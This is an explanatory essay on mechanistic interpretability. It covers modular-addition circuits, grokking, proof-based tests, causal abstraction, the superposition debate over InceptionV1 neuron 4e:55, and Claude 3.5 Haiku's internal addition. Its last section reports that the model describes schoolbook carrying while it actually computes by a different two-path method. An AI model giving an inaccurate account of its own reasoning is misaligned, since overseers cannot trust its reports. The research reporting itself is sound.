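| 20 | 0.986 | 0.925 | 1.91 |

Two circles separate 17 from 18 but not very well from 20, because three steps of 127 degrees end up almost back at the start. The real network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it gave them equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than about 2.6.

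### Checking the explanation against the network

The formula for the scores, with a suitable weight for each frequency, accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the 1.4 million scores the network produces over all its inputs. But a network that worked differently might produce similar scores, so Nanda and colleagues also examined the steps between input and scores.

Of the 512 units, 433 closely follow a simple formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. The last set of weights consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers used the first of these patterns to read the units' activations, they got 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), plus some smaller terms. The identity in step 2 requires the two coefficients to be equal in size, and they nearly are.

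They then changed the network and measured its loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten patterns | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten patterns and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Without the ten patterns, the network does worse than if it gave every answer the same probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else made the network slightly better, which suggests the parts the explanation leaves out are mostly noise and not a second way of adding.

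### A circuit that formed before anyone could see it

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised a table. Its test accuracy stayed low for thousands of epochs, or passes through the training data, then jumped to nearly 100 per cent around epoch 10,000. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

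The explanation let the researchers see what was happening before the jump. They went back to saved versions of the network and measured two losses. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the scores, to see how well the adding circuit worked by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. Removing them should hardly affect a network that has memorised the pairs, but should make one that calculates the answers perform much worse.

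During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually switching from memory to calculation, even on pairs it already got right. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost the memorised answers.

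Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every weight a little at each step. This favours the adding circuit, which needs smaller weights than the memorised table. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never switched.

The explanation showed that most of the circuit had already formed by about epoch 10,000, when accuracy alone would have suggested that the network had only just learned to add. However, the researchers needed the finished network to find out which five frequencies to track, and they say they could not have predicted when the jump in accuracy would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls grokking the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated such measures of a circuit's progress, and notes that they usually find them by working backwards from the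 finished network.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks can use different methods to do the same sums. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add on a 59-hour clock. One had ordinary attention heads and used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong's team named the clock. The other had heads that always gave a and b equal weight. It also placed the numbers on circles, but it used a method nobody had described before, which the team named the pizza.

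The pizza method starts by averaging the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies on the line from the centre to 3. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies on the same line, closer to the centre. The midpoint of 8 and 10, which also add up to 6 on a 12-hour clock, lies on the continuation of that line towards 9. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. The resulting score for each circle is

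|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, and is zero when they are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the method gives the same result for both pairs even though the answers are 8 and 10. The network reduces this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the clock network.

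With only one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. Someone who knows the mechanism can therefore predict which sums a damaged pizza network will get wrong, which is one of the benefits explanations are supposed to bring.

The two methods also need different operations. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes clock networks as adding angles and pizza networks as adding vectors. Adding angles requires multiplying numbers derived from a by numbers derived from b, which ordinary attention can do. The pizza method needs only averages and absolute values. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from constant to ordinary, networks switched abruptly from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method at once, and others used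 more complicated methods that involved no circles.

Comparing formulas with outputs is a poor way to tell clock and pizza networks apart. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula accounts for 81 per cent of the variance in an ideal pizza network's scores, and the pizza formula accounts for the same share in an ideal clock network's. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a pizza network whose scores fitted the clock formula better (98 per cent of the variance) than the pizza formula (86 per cent). They traced this to a weak second frequency in each unit, twice the main one, which raises the right answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite. This makes the final scores look like a clock network's, even though the network mostly uses the pizza method.

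Others have found related methods in new settings. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that putting the numbers in a different order reveals a clear pattern in networks trained to multiply on such a clock, which researchers had thought used every frequency at once. On a 7-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. Multiplication then becomes addition of exponents, which a clock can do. For example, multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the products from step 2 in a network that receives pictures of two numbers and draws a picture of their sum.

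### Testing an explanation with a proof

Yip and colleagues also pointed out a gap in the earlier explanations. Nanda's team had described the inputs and outputs of the 512 units, but not how the units turn one into the other. Zhong's team had checked this step by running it on every possible input, which confirms what the units do but requires no understanding of how they do it.

For pizza networks, Yip and colleagues found that the units approximate an area. Students learn to estimate the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles, and each unit contributes one rectangle. With enough units, the total for a given frequency comes close to

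∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs.

To measure how much this explains, they used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method is to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy and see how short the proof can be. Gross and colleagues tried it on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. One proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. These networks use a simple mechanism in which they attend far more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Checking for this mechanism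 in the weights can let a proof skip most of the inputs.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the network's three main pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Each unexplained part may be small, but the proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer in the wrong direction together. Across 102 kinds of proof, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations seemed to give better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test for any causal-mechanistic explanation, however researchers came up with it. The test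 is demanding because an explanation that merely sounds right won't shorten the proof.

The addition network, one of the best understood in the field, does only moderately well on it. Yip and colleagues proved, without running every input, that the rectangles miss the true area by at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, but the actual error is only 3 to 5 per cent. They say the gap exists because they do not fully understand how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel out.

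### Matching an algorithm to a network

Many researchers use a general theory called causal abstraction to say when a network carries out a given algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle shows two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks the left pair, then the right pair, and then compares the two results.

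Suppose a network solves the puzzle, and a researcher thinks one group of its units stores the result for the left pair. She can test this with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's activity from one input to another.

- She runs the network on a circle and a circle, then a star and a square. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is no.
- She runs it on a circle and a square, then a star and a star, and records the activations of the group. The left pair doesn't match this time.
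- She runs the first input again, but overwrites the group with the recorded activations.

If she is right, the network should now behave as if neither pair matched and change its answer to yes. She repeats this with many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's. If the two always agree under such interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

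A network rarely stores the result for the left pair in a tidy group of units, so researchers look for an alignment map. This is a reversible function that converts the activations into new quantities, one of which may store the result. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In a network trained on this puzzle, a rotation was enough to reveal the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that the network's layers keep all the information about the input, that every output remains reachable from each layer, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

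The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but their experiments also tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The models received sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a sufficiently flexible map, the untrained models matched an algorithm for this task in 100 per cent of the interventions. Random weights scramble the input but preserve the information in it. A powerful map can unscramble the input, solve the problem itself, and find activations that produce the required output, so the test can attribute the map's computation to the network.

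Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that, in a minimal sense, every such network implements every such algorithm, because a researcher with the map can control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs that nobody has tried. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by using the obvious algorithm, she should be able to solve it with arrows pointing up or down. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this. They compare the theorem to Richens and Everitt's result that robust agents must have learned a causal model, since both guarantee that some structure exists but neither specifies how the system represents it.

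Some of Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. A map trained on sentences with one set of names mostly failed on sentences with another set. Linear maps also did much better on trained language models than on random ones. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should play a large part in judging such explanations.

Restricting the maps is therefore a sensible precaution, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts only linear maps of limited size. But false explanations can still pass the test with a linear map, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They describe a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular or plural subjects, and imagine adding one unit that records whether the subject is male or female and connects to nothing. A linear map can combine this unit with the direction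 in the activations that controls the verb. Swapping the combined quantity between "the man" and "the woman" then changes "is" to "are". The model passes the test for a rule that makes verbs depend on gender, although it never uses gender to choose a verb. The researchers found similar false features in real models, in tasks on grammar and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing intervention tests is necessary for an explanation to be faithful, but not sufficient.

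The explanation of Nanda's network is less exposed to this problem than most. Nanda and colleagues used the Fourier transform, a standard way to break any pattern into waves, rather than training a flexible map until it gave the result they wanted. The transform would not have shown a small set of frequencies if the network had not used one. They also found the same five frequencies in the embedding, the units and the last weights, an agreement that a parasite feature would be unlikely to produce.

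### How good an explanation it is

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose four conditions for a mechanistic explanation of a network. It must be about the network itself, not a larger system that contains it. It must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions exist in the network. It must also be causal-mechanistic, which for them means that it follows the process from beginning to end without gaps, and it must be falsifiable.

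The account of the addition network clearly meets three of these conditions. It is about a single network, anyone can measure the five frequencies in the weights, and it would have been refuted if removing those frequencies had made no difference. It nearly meets the causal-mechanistic condition, but in 2023 the 512 units were still a gap in the account. Yip and colleagues have since filled much of that gap, though for pizza networks rather than for Nanda's clock.

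Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The clock formula matches the outputs of Yip's pizza network almost perfectly but is wrong about how the network computes them, so it is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

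The explanation also does well by older philosophical standards. It lets us answer Woodward's what-if questions, such as what would happen without frequency 14, and it identifies parts, activities and an organisation, as Machamer and colleagues require. It partly addresses Franklin-Hall and Weslake's worry about detail, because a person can work out the answers from five frequencies but hardly from more than 200,000 weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that how much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Five frequencies are enough to understand how the network adds, but not to prove a tight limit on its errors.

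Reverse-engineering the network took a great deal of manual work, even though it was tiny and people already understood its task. Nanda and colleagues say that larger models will need automated methods, and that their two measures of progress apply only to small networks on this particular task.

Their account of the finished circuit also doesn't explain why training produced it. Part of the reason is chance, since *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that in a simpler two-layer network, the random starting weights determine which frequencies the network ends up with. Another part is competition between the circuit that memorises answers and the one that calculates them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have developed Nanda's point about weight decay into a theory that compares how efficiently the two circuits use their weights. The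 theory predicted two new effects, which experiments confirmed, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses the general method after learning it. Although this is one of the most successful explanations of why the network learned to add, it isn't mechanistic by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. They don't count it as ontic, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency and not on parts that anyone has found in the network.

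## A neuron that responds to cats and cars, and two explanations of it

Nanda's team could check their account of the addition network against the known rules of arithmetic. Researchers have no such reference for InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. They have to infer the function of each unit, usually called a neuron, mostly by looking at the pictures that activate it. Some neurons respond to curves at a particular angle. Neuron 4e:55 was harder to interpret because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

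In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues used a neuron that responds to cats and cars as a clear example of a polysemantic neuron, one with several unrelated meanings. The leading explanation was that a network with too few neurons uses the same one to represent unrelated things. In October 2026 Cammarata announced that this had been a mistake. He now argues that the neuron detects a V shape, which both a cat's face and the front of a car form.

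Either explanation could fit the pictures, but the two lead to different kinds of research. If networks mix concepts arbitrarily, researchers have to undo the mixture before they can learn much from a single neuron. Otherwise, they can study the neurons directly.

### Five features in two neurons

Researchers call the packing superposition. A network in superposition stores each feature as a direction across several neurons, which lets it represent more features than it has neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with five concepts and two neurons. The arithmetic is easy if the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle and the neurons can have negative activations:

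| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Flower | −0.31 | 0.95 |
| Boat | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| House | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| Car | 0.81 | −0.59 |

Neuron A has the same activation for a cat as for a car, though cats and cars are unrelated. A later neuron can still detect cats by calculating 0.81A + 0.59B. The sum is 1.00 for a cat, 0.31 for a car or a flower, and −0.81 for a boat or a house. If the later neuron then subtracts 0.31 and sets negative results to zero, it responds only to the cat.

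The scheme fails when certain features appear together. A picture of a cat and a boat gives A = −0.19 and B = 0.59, the same values as a flower at 62 per cent of its usual strength. The network will detect a faint flower and miss both the cat and the boat. But if each feature appears independently in 1 picture in 100, this kind of clash happens in only about 1 picture in 2,000. Superposition is therefore worth the occasional error when features are rare, and a layer with hundreds of neurons has room for a great many directions that barely interfere.

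The idea made sense of some discouraging results. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts a 2013 report that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Later work on a small language model found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron.

To undo the packing, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It turns a layer's activations, x, into a longer list of features, f, most of which should be zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Training minimises

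‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example, a successful sparse autoencoder would turn A = 0.81 and B = 0.59 into one active feature, which a researcher could label "cat".

Training would probably fail to identify the cat and the boat. Cat and boat at full strength reconstruct the activations perfectly, and so does flower alone at 0.62. The second term of the loss is 2λ for the correct explanation and 0.62λ for the incorrect one, so training favours flower. Preferring simpler explanations usually helps find the right features, but here it leads to the wrong one.

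Sparse autoencoders have nevertheless found features in InceptionV1 that people missed. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set researchers had found by examining single neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. This is evidence that examining single neurons doesn't reveal everything, at least in the early layers, though neuron 4e:55 is much deeper in the network.

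### The V shape

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that neuron 4e:55 also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes lower its activation, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, found more than a hundred similar neurons in InceptionV1, each of which responds to a particular pose in cars, dogs and other objects.

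According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the headlines suggested, because in both explanations cats and cars activate the neuron, and only the reason differs. If the reason is superposition, training could have paired cats with teapots almost as easily, whereas Cammarata's explanation rules out that pairing because a teapot is round and lacks the V.

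Someone who accepts the V explanation can predict that the corner of a pool table will activate the neuron, while superposition gives no reason to expect pool tables rather than teapots.

One neuron can't show how networks work in general, so the larger argument in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is about training. In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture but kept its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the problem, retraining without adding any should not have fixed it. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts but did not mix unrelated ones. For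 example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for that layer, if "easy to interpret" means the same thing for every network. It is less direct evidence about the original network, since the improved one might have learned differently. Cammarata partly addresses this by also retraining the original architecture and tracking its hardest-to-interpret neurons as they developed. He says they expanded to cover related concepts without picking up unrelated ones.

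Cammarata also goes back to the circuit used to introduce superposition in 2020. There, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and he and Olah thought the network was storing the car in them for later neurons to read out. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he has never seen another example and knows of nobody who has published one. In the invented network above, the packing is useful because a later neuron calculates 0.81A + 0.59B. If no later neuron reads a mixture, there is little reason to think the network is storing anything in it.

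He calls what happens instead recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function and develops related ones from it, which can lead to others in turn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated, but each step makes sense when its development is followed in order.

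### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata bases his claims about language models on audits, in which people and AI tools examine a sample of neurons and try to say what each one does. GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of them were interpretable by his project's most generous measure. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

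For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he counts "poles" instead of neurons. A neuron in this model can have positive or negative activations, and each sign is a pole. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and that nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

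These percentages are hard to compare because being interpretable by a 2023 measure and having one main meaning are different standards. The rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much clearer GPT-2 XL has become. Counting poles instead of neurons also makes a model look cleaner, since a neuron that responded to boats at one pole and to tax law at the other would count as two clean poles. With a sample of 500, chance could move the 70 per cent figure by about 4 points in either direction, which is too little to affect the comparison.

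Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata concedes part of this. The percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron in the audit responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor could count these as one meaning or as three related ones. Cammarata doesn't think much depends on this choice, and says he included an overall number only because early readers felt lost without one.

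Other critics doubt that the audits matter much even if they are right. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure does not contradict Cammarata's, because a list of what most neurons respond to does not explain how they work together. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could together form part of a plan to take over the world, and labels for the two neurons would not reveal the plan.

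Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He has also moved away from the idea that a neuron has a single meaning, and *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him calling whether it has one "almost the wrong question". In the same passage he compares a neuron to control flow, the part of a computer program that decides which instructions run next. A neuron would then be something like a gate, and the question would be what it lets through. This is a reasonable answer to Nanda, but it makes the 90 per cent figure less important than the essay's readers thought.

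### From a description to a prediction

A description of a neuron should at least predict when it will fire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a short description of it. A second model then used only the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison was random text.

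Random text is an easy comparison, because a passage about shipwrecks differs from most other passages in many ways. Suppose a neuron fires on 1 passage in 100, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time both for passages that activate it and for passages that don't. In 10,000 passages, the judge will pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 495 that don't, so only 16 per cent of its picks will be right. Near misses would be a harder test. The descriptions "Titanic" and "ocean voyages" may do equally well against random text, but they give different predictions for a passage about the Mayflower.

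The second test used interventions. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, then replaced it with activations simulated from the description alone. Where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73 per cent of the damage they considered recoverable. They also had a model write new text from the description, and this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard to do with only a list of past examples, so it is a better sign of understanding than the 95 per cent.

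Both tests concentrate on strong activations, but most activations are weak. To see how much the weak ones matter, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations for each token to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so an explanation that covers only strong activations leaves out little that affects the model's average performance. It could still leave out something rare and important that has little effect on the average.

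The result also depends on which neurons are counted. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and Tigges and colleagues left alone one sub-network that is always active. inneratom-ai (2026) reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons when that sub-network is included. Across 23 models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each must keep to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect description of each neuron, a person would still have to work out how so many of them combine.

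Examining a neuron's effect on later layers can change which explanation seems right. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that responds both to John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and to the evangelist John. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John", though its inputs alone look as arbitrary as cats and cars once did. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which supports Nanda's point about combinations.

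### Judging explanations that both fit

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have also proposed a set of virtues for comparing explanations, which they draw from several traditions in the philosophy of science. Explanations should be accurate, simple, and precise enough to rule a lot out. They should unify facts that seemed separate, and be fruitful, leading to new discoveries. They should also be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, which means that changing the details would spoil the explanation.

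The V explanation does well on this list. It is short, it rules out snail shells, and replacing the V with a circle would give the wrong predictions. Superposition is much easier to vary as an explanation of neuron 4e:55, because it would explain a neuron that responded to cats and teapots just as well. It is more precise as a theory of networks in general, since it implies that smaller networks should mix more unrelated things and that later neurons should read the mixtures. Cammarata says both predictions failed in InceptionV1.

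Recursive generalization has its own weakness here, because a determined person can connect almost any two things by a chain of small steps. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The example is clever, but it also shows how easily someone looking for a common thread can find one.

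Cammarata's most convincing cases are those where he could have failed to find a common thread among the inputs a neuron responds to. He found a neuron in a large language model that mostly fired on "pr", but also on scrambled-looking strings in web addresses and on some Bengali. He expected this to be an arbitrary mixture at last. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

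The explanation has also led to useful results so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods and help an auditor find hidden behaviours, though they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. But a neuron can be useful for steering even if its description is incomplete.

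### Several explanations at once

Sometimes more than one explanation passes every test. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 with networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of the two inputs is on". One algorithm for this function checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another checks whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

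Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the interchange tests of causal abstraction, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network. So a researcher who stops after finding one explanation that passes the usual tests doesn't know how many others would have passed. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Any explanation that helps predict and control a network may be enough for someone with only those goals, but finding out how the network works requires stricter tests.

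The scores used to judge sparse autoencoders have a related problem. When researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, the features scored about as well on common measures of interpretability as features from trained models. One possible reason is that text is full of sparse, recognisable patterns, which random weights largely preserve. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but a high average score does not show which ones.

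Audits of neurons need the same kind of baseline. If an auditor could find one main function for 60 per cent of random mixtures of neurons, a figure of 90 per cent for real neurons would mean much less than it seems to. inneratom-ai found a hint of this problem in two mixture-of-experts models. The neurons looked selective partly because the models had sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons, and sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied sorts tokens differently, and inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on it.

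Auditors may also overrate their own understanding. In a 2002 study, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks, then to write out step by step how each device works and rate themselves again. People gave themselves lower ratings the second time, and the drop was larger for devices than for facts or the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

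Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the V in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. His quick recognition is weak evidence by itself, since he had once found superposition convincing too. Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered gaps in their knowledge when they had to produce an explanation and use it. A comparable exercise for neuron 4e:55 would be to draw new pictures, such as a V with no cat or car in it and a cat curled into a ball, and, before running the network on them, write down how strongly each should activate the neuron.

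## How a language model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

A language model, unlike a neuron in an image network, can be asked how it did a sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. Asked how, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1. When the researchers traced the calculation inside the network, they found a different method.

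It is easy to confuse whether the model has a method of adding that works on new sums with whether it can report that method.

### Two paths to 95

To add 36 and 59, Claude uses two sets of features in parallel. One set estimates the size of the answer. It includes a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other set works out the last digit exactly. It includes a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results determine the answer, 95. For example, if "near 92" means 87 to 97, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

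The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, explain why the network needs such entries. The total input to a feature is one amount that depends on the first number, p, plus another that depends on the second, q, and the feature is active only if the total is positive. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, because both make 5. By simple rearrangement,

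[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

Both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature will then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. A network built this way can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so it first has to detect particular pairs and then group the pairs that have the same sum.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing features in the model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2. They therefore warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted the rest of the path that estimates rough size but did not change the last digit.

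The answer of 98 doesn't by itself rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. A better test would replace the feature for 6 and 9 with one for a pair that carries nothing, such as 1 and 3. Carrying would then give 84, while the two-path method should give 94. Suppressing the last-digit features gives better evidence against carrying, because it left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact, and carrying requires the last digits to work out the tens.

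The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so this one should end at minute 45. It was also active in a list of references, on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the model correctly predicted 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

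This is good evidence that Claude has a general method rather than a list of memorised sums. It is less clear how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the two numbers. Lindsey and colleagues leave both questions to future work.

### How to trace a calculation

The researchers found the two paths with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. They build the graph in five stages.

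1. Train a replacement model. A second network learns to reproduce the output of the model's layers of neurons, using features of which only a few are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it predicts what a layer will do to its input. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on a typical token.
2. Add error terms. The replacement is never exact, so for the prompt under study the researchers add whatever it missed. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one token to another. The patched replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
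3. Draw the arrows. The effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. All the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
4. Prune. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts that hardly affect the output. This usually cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
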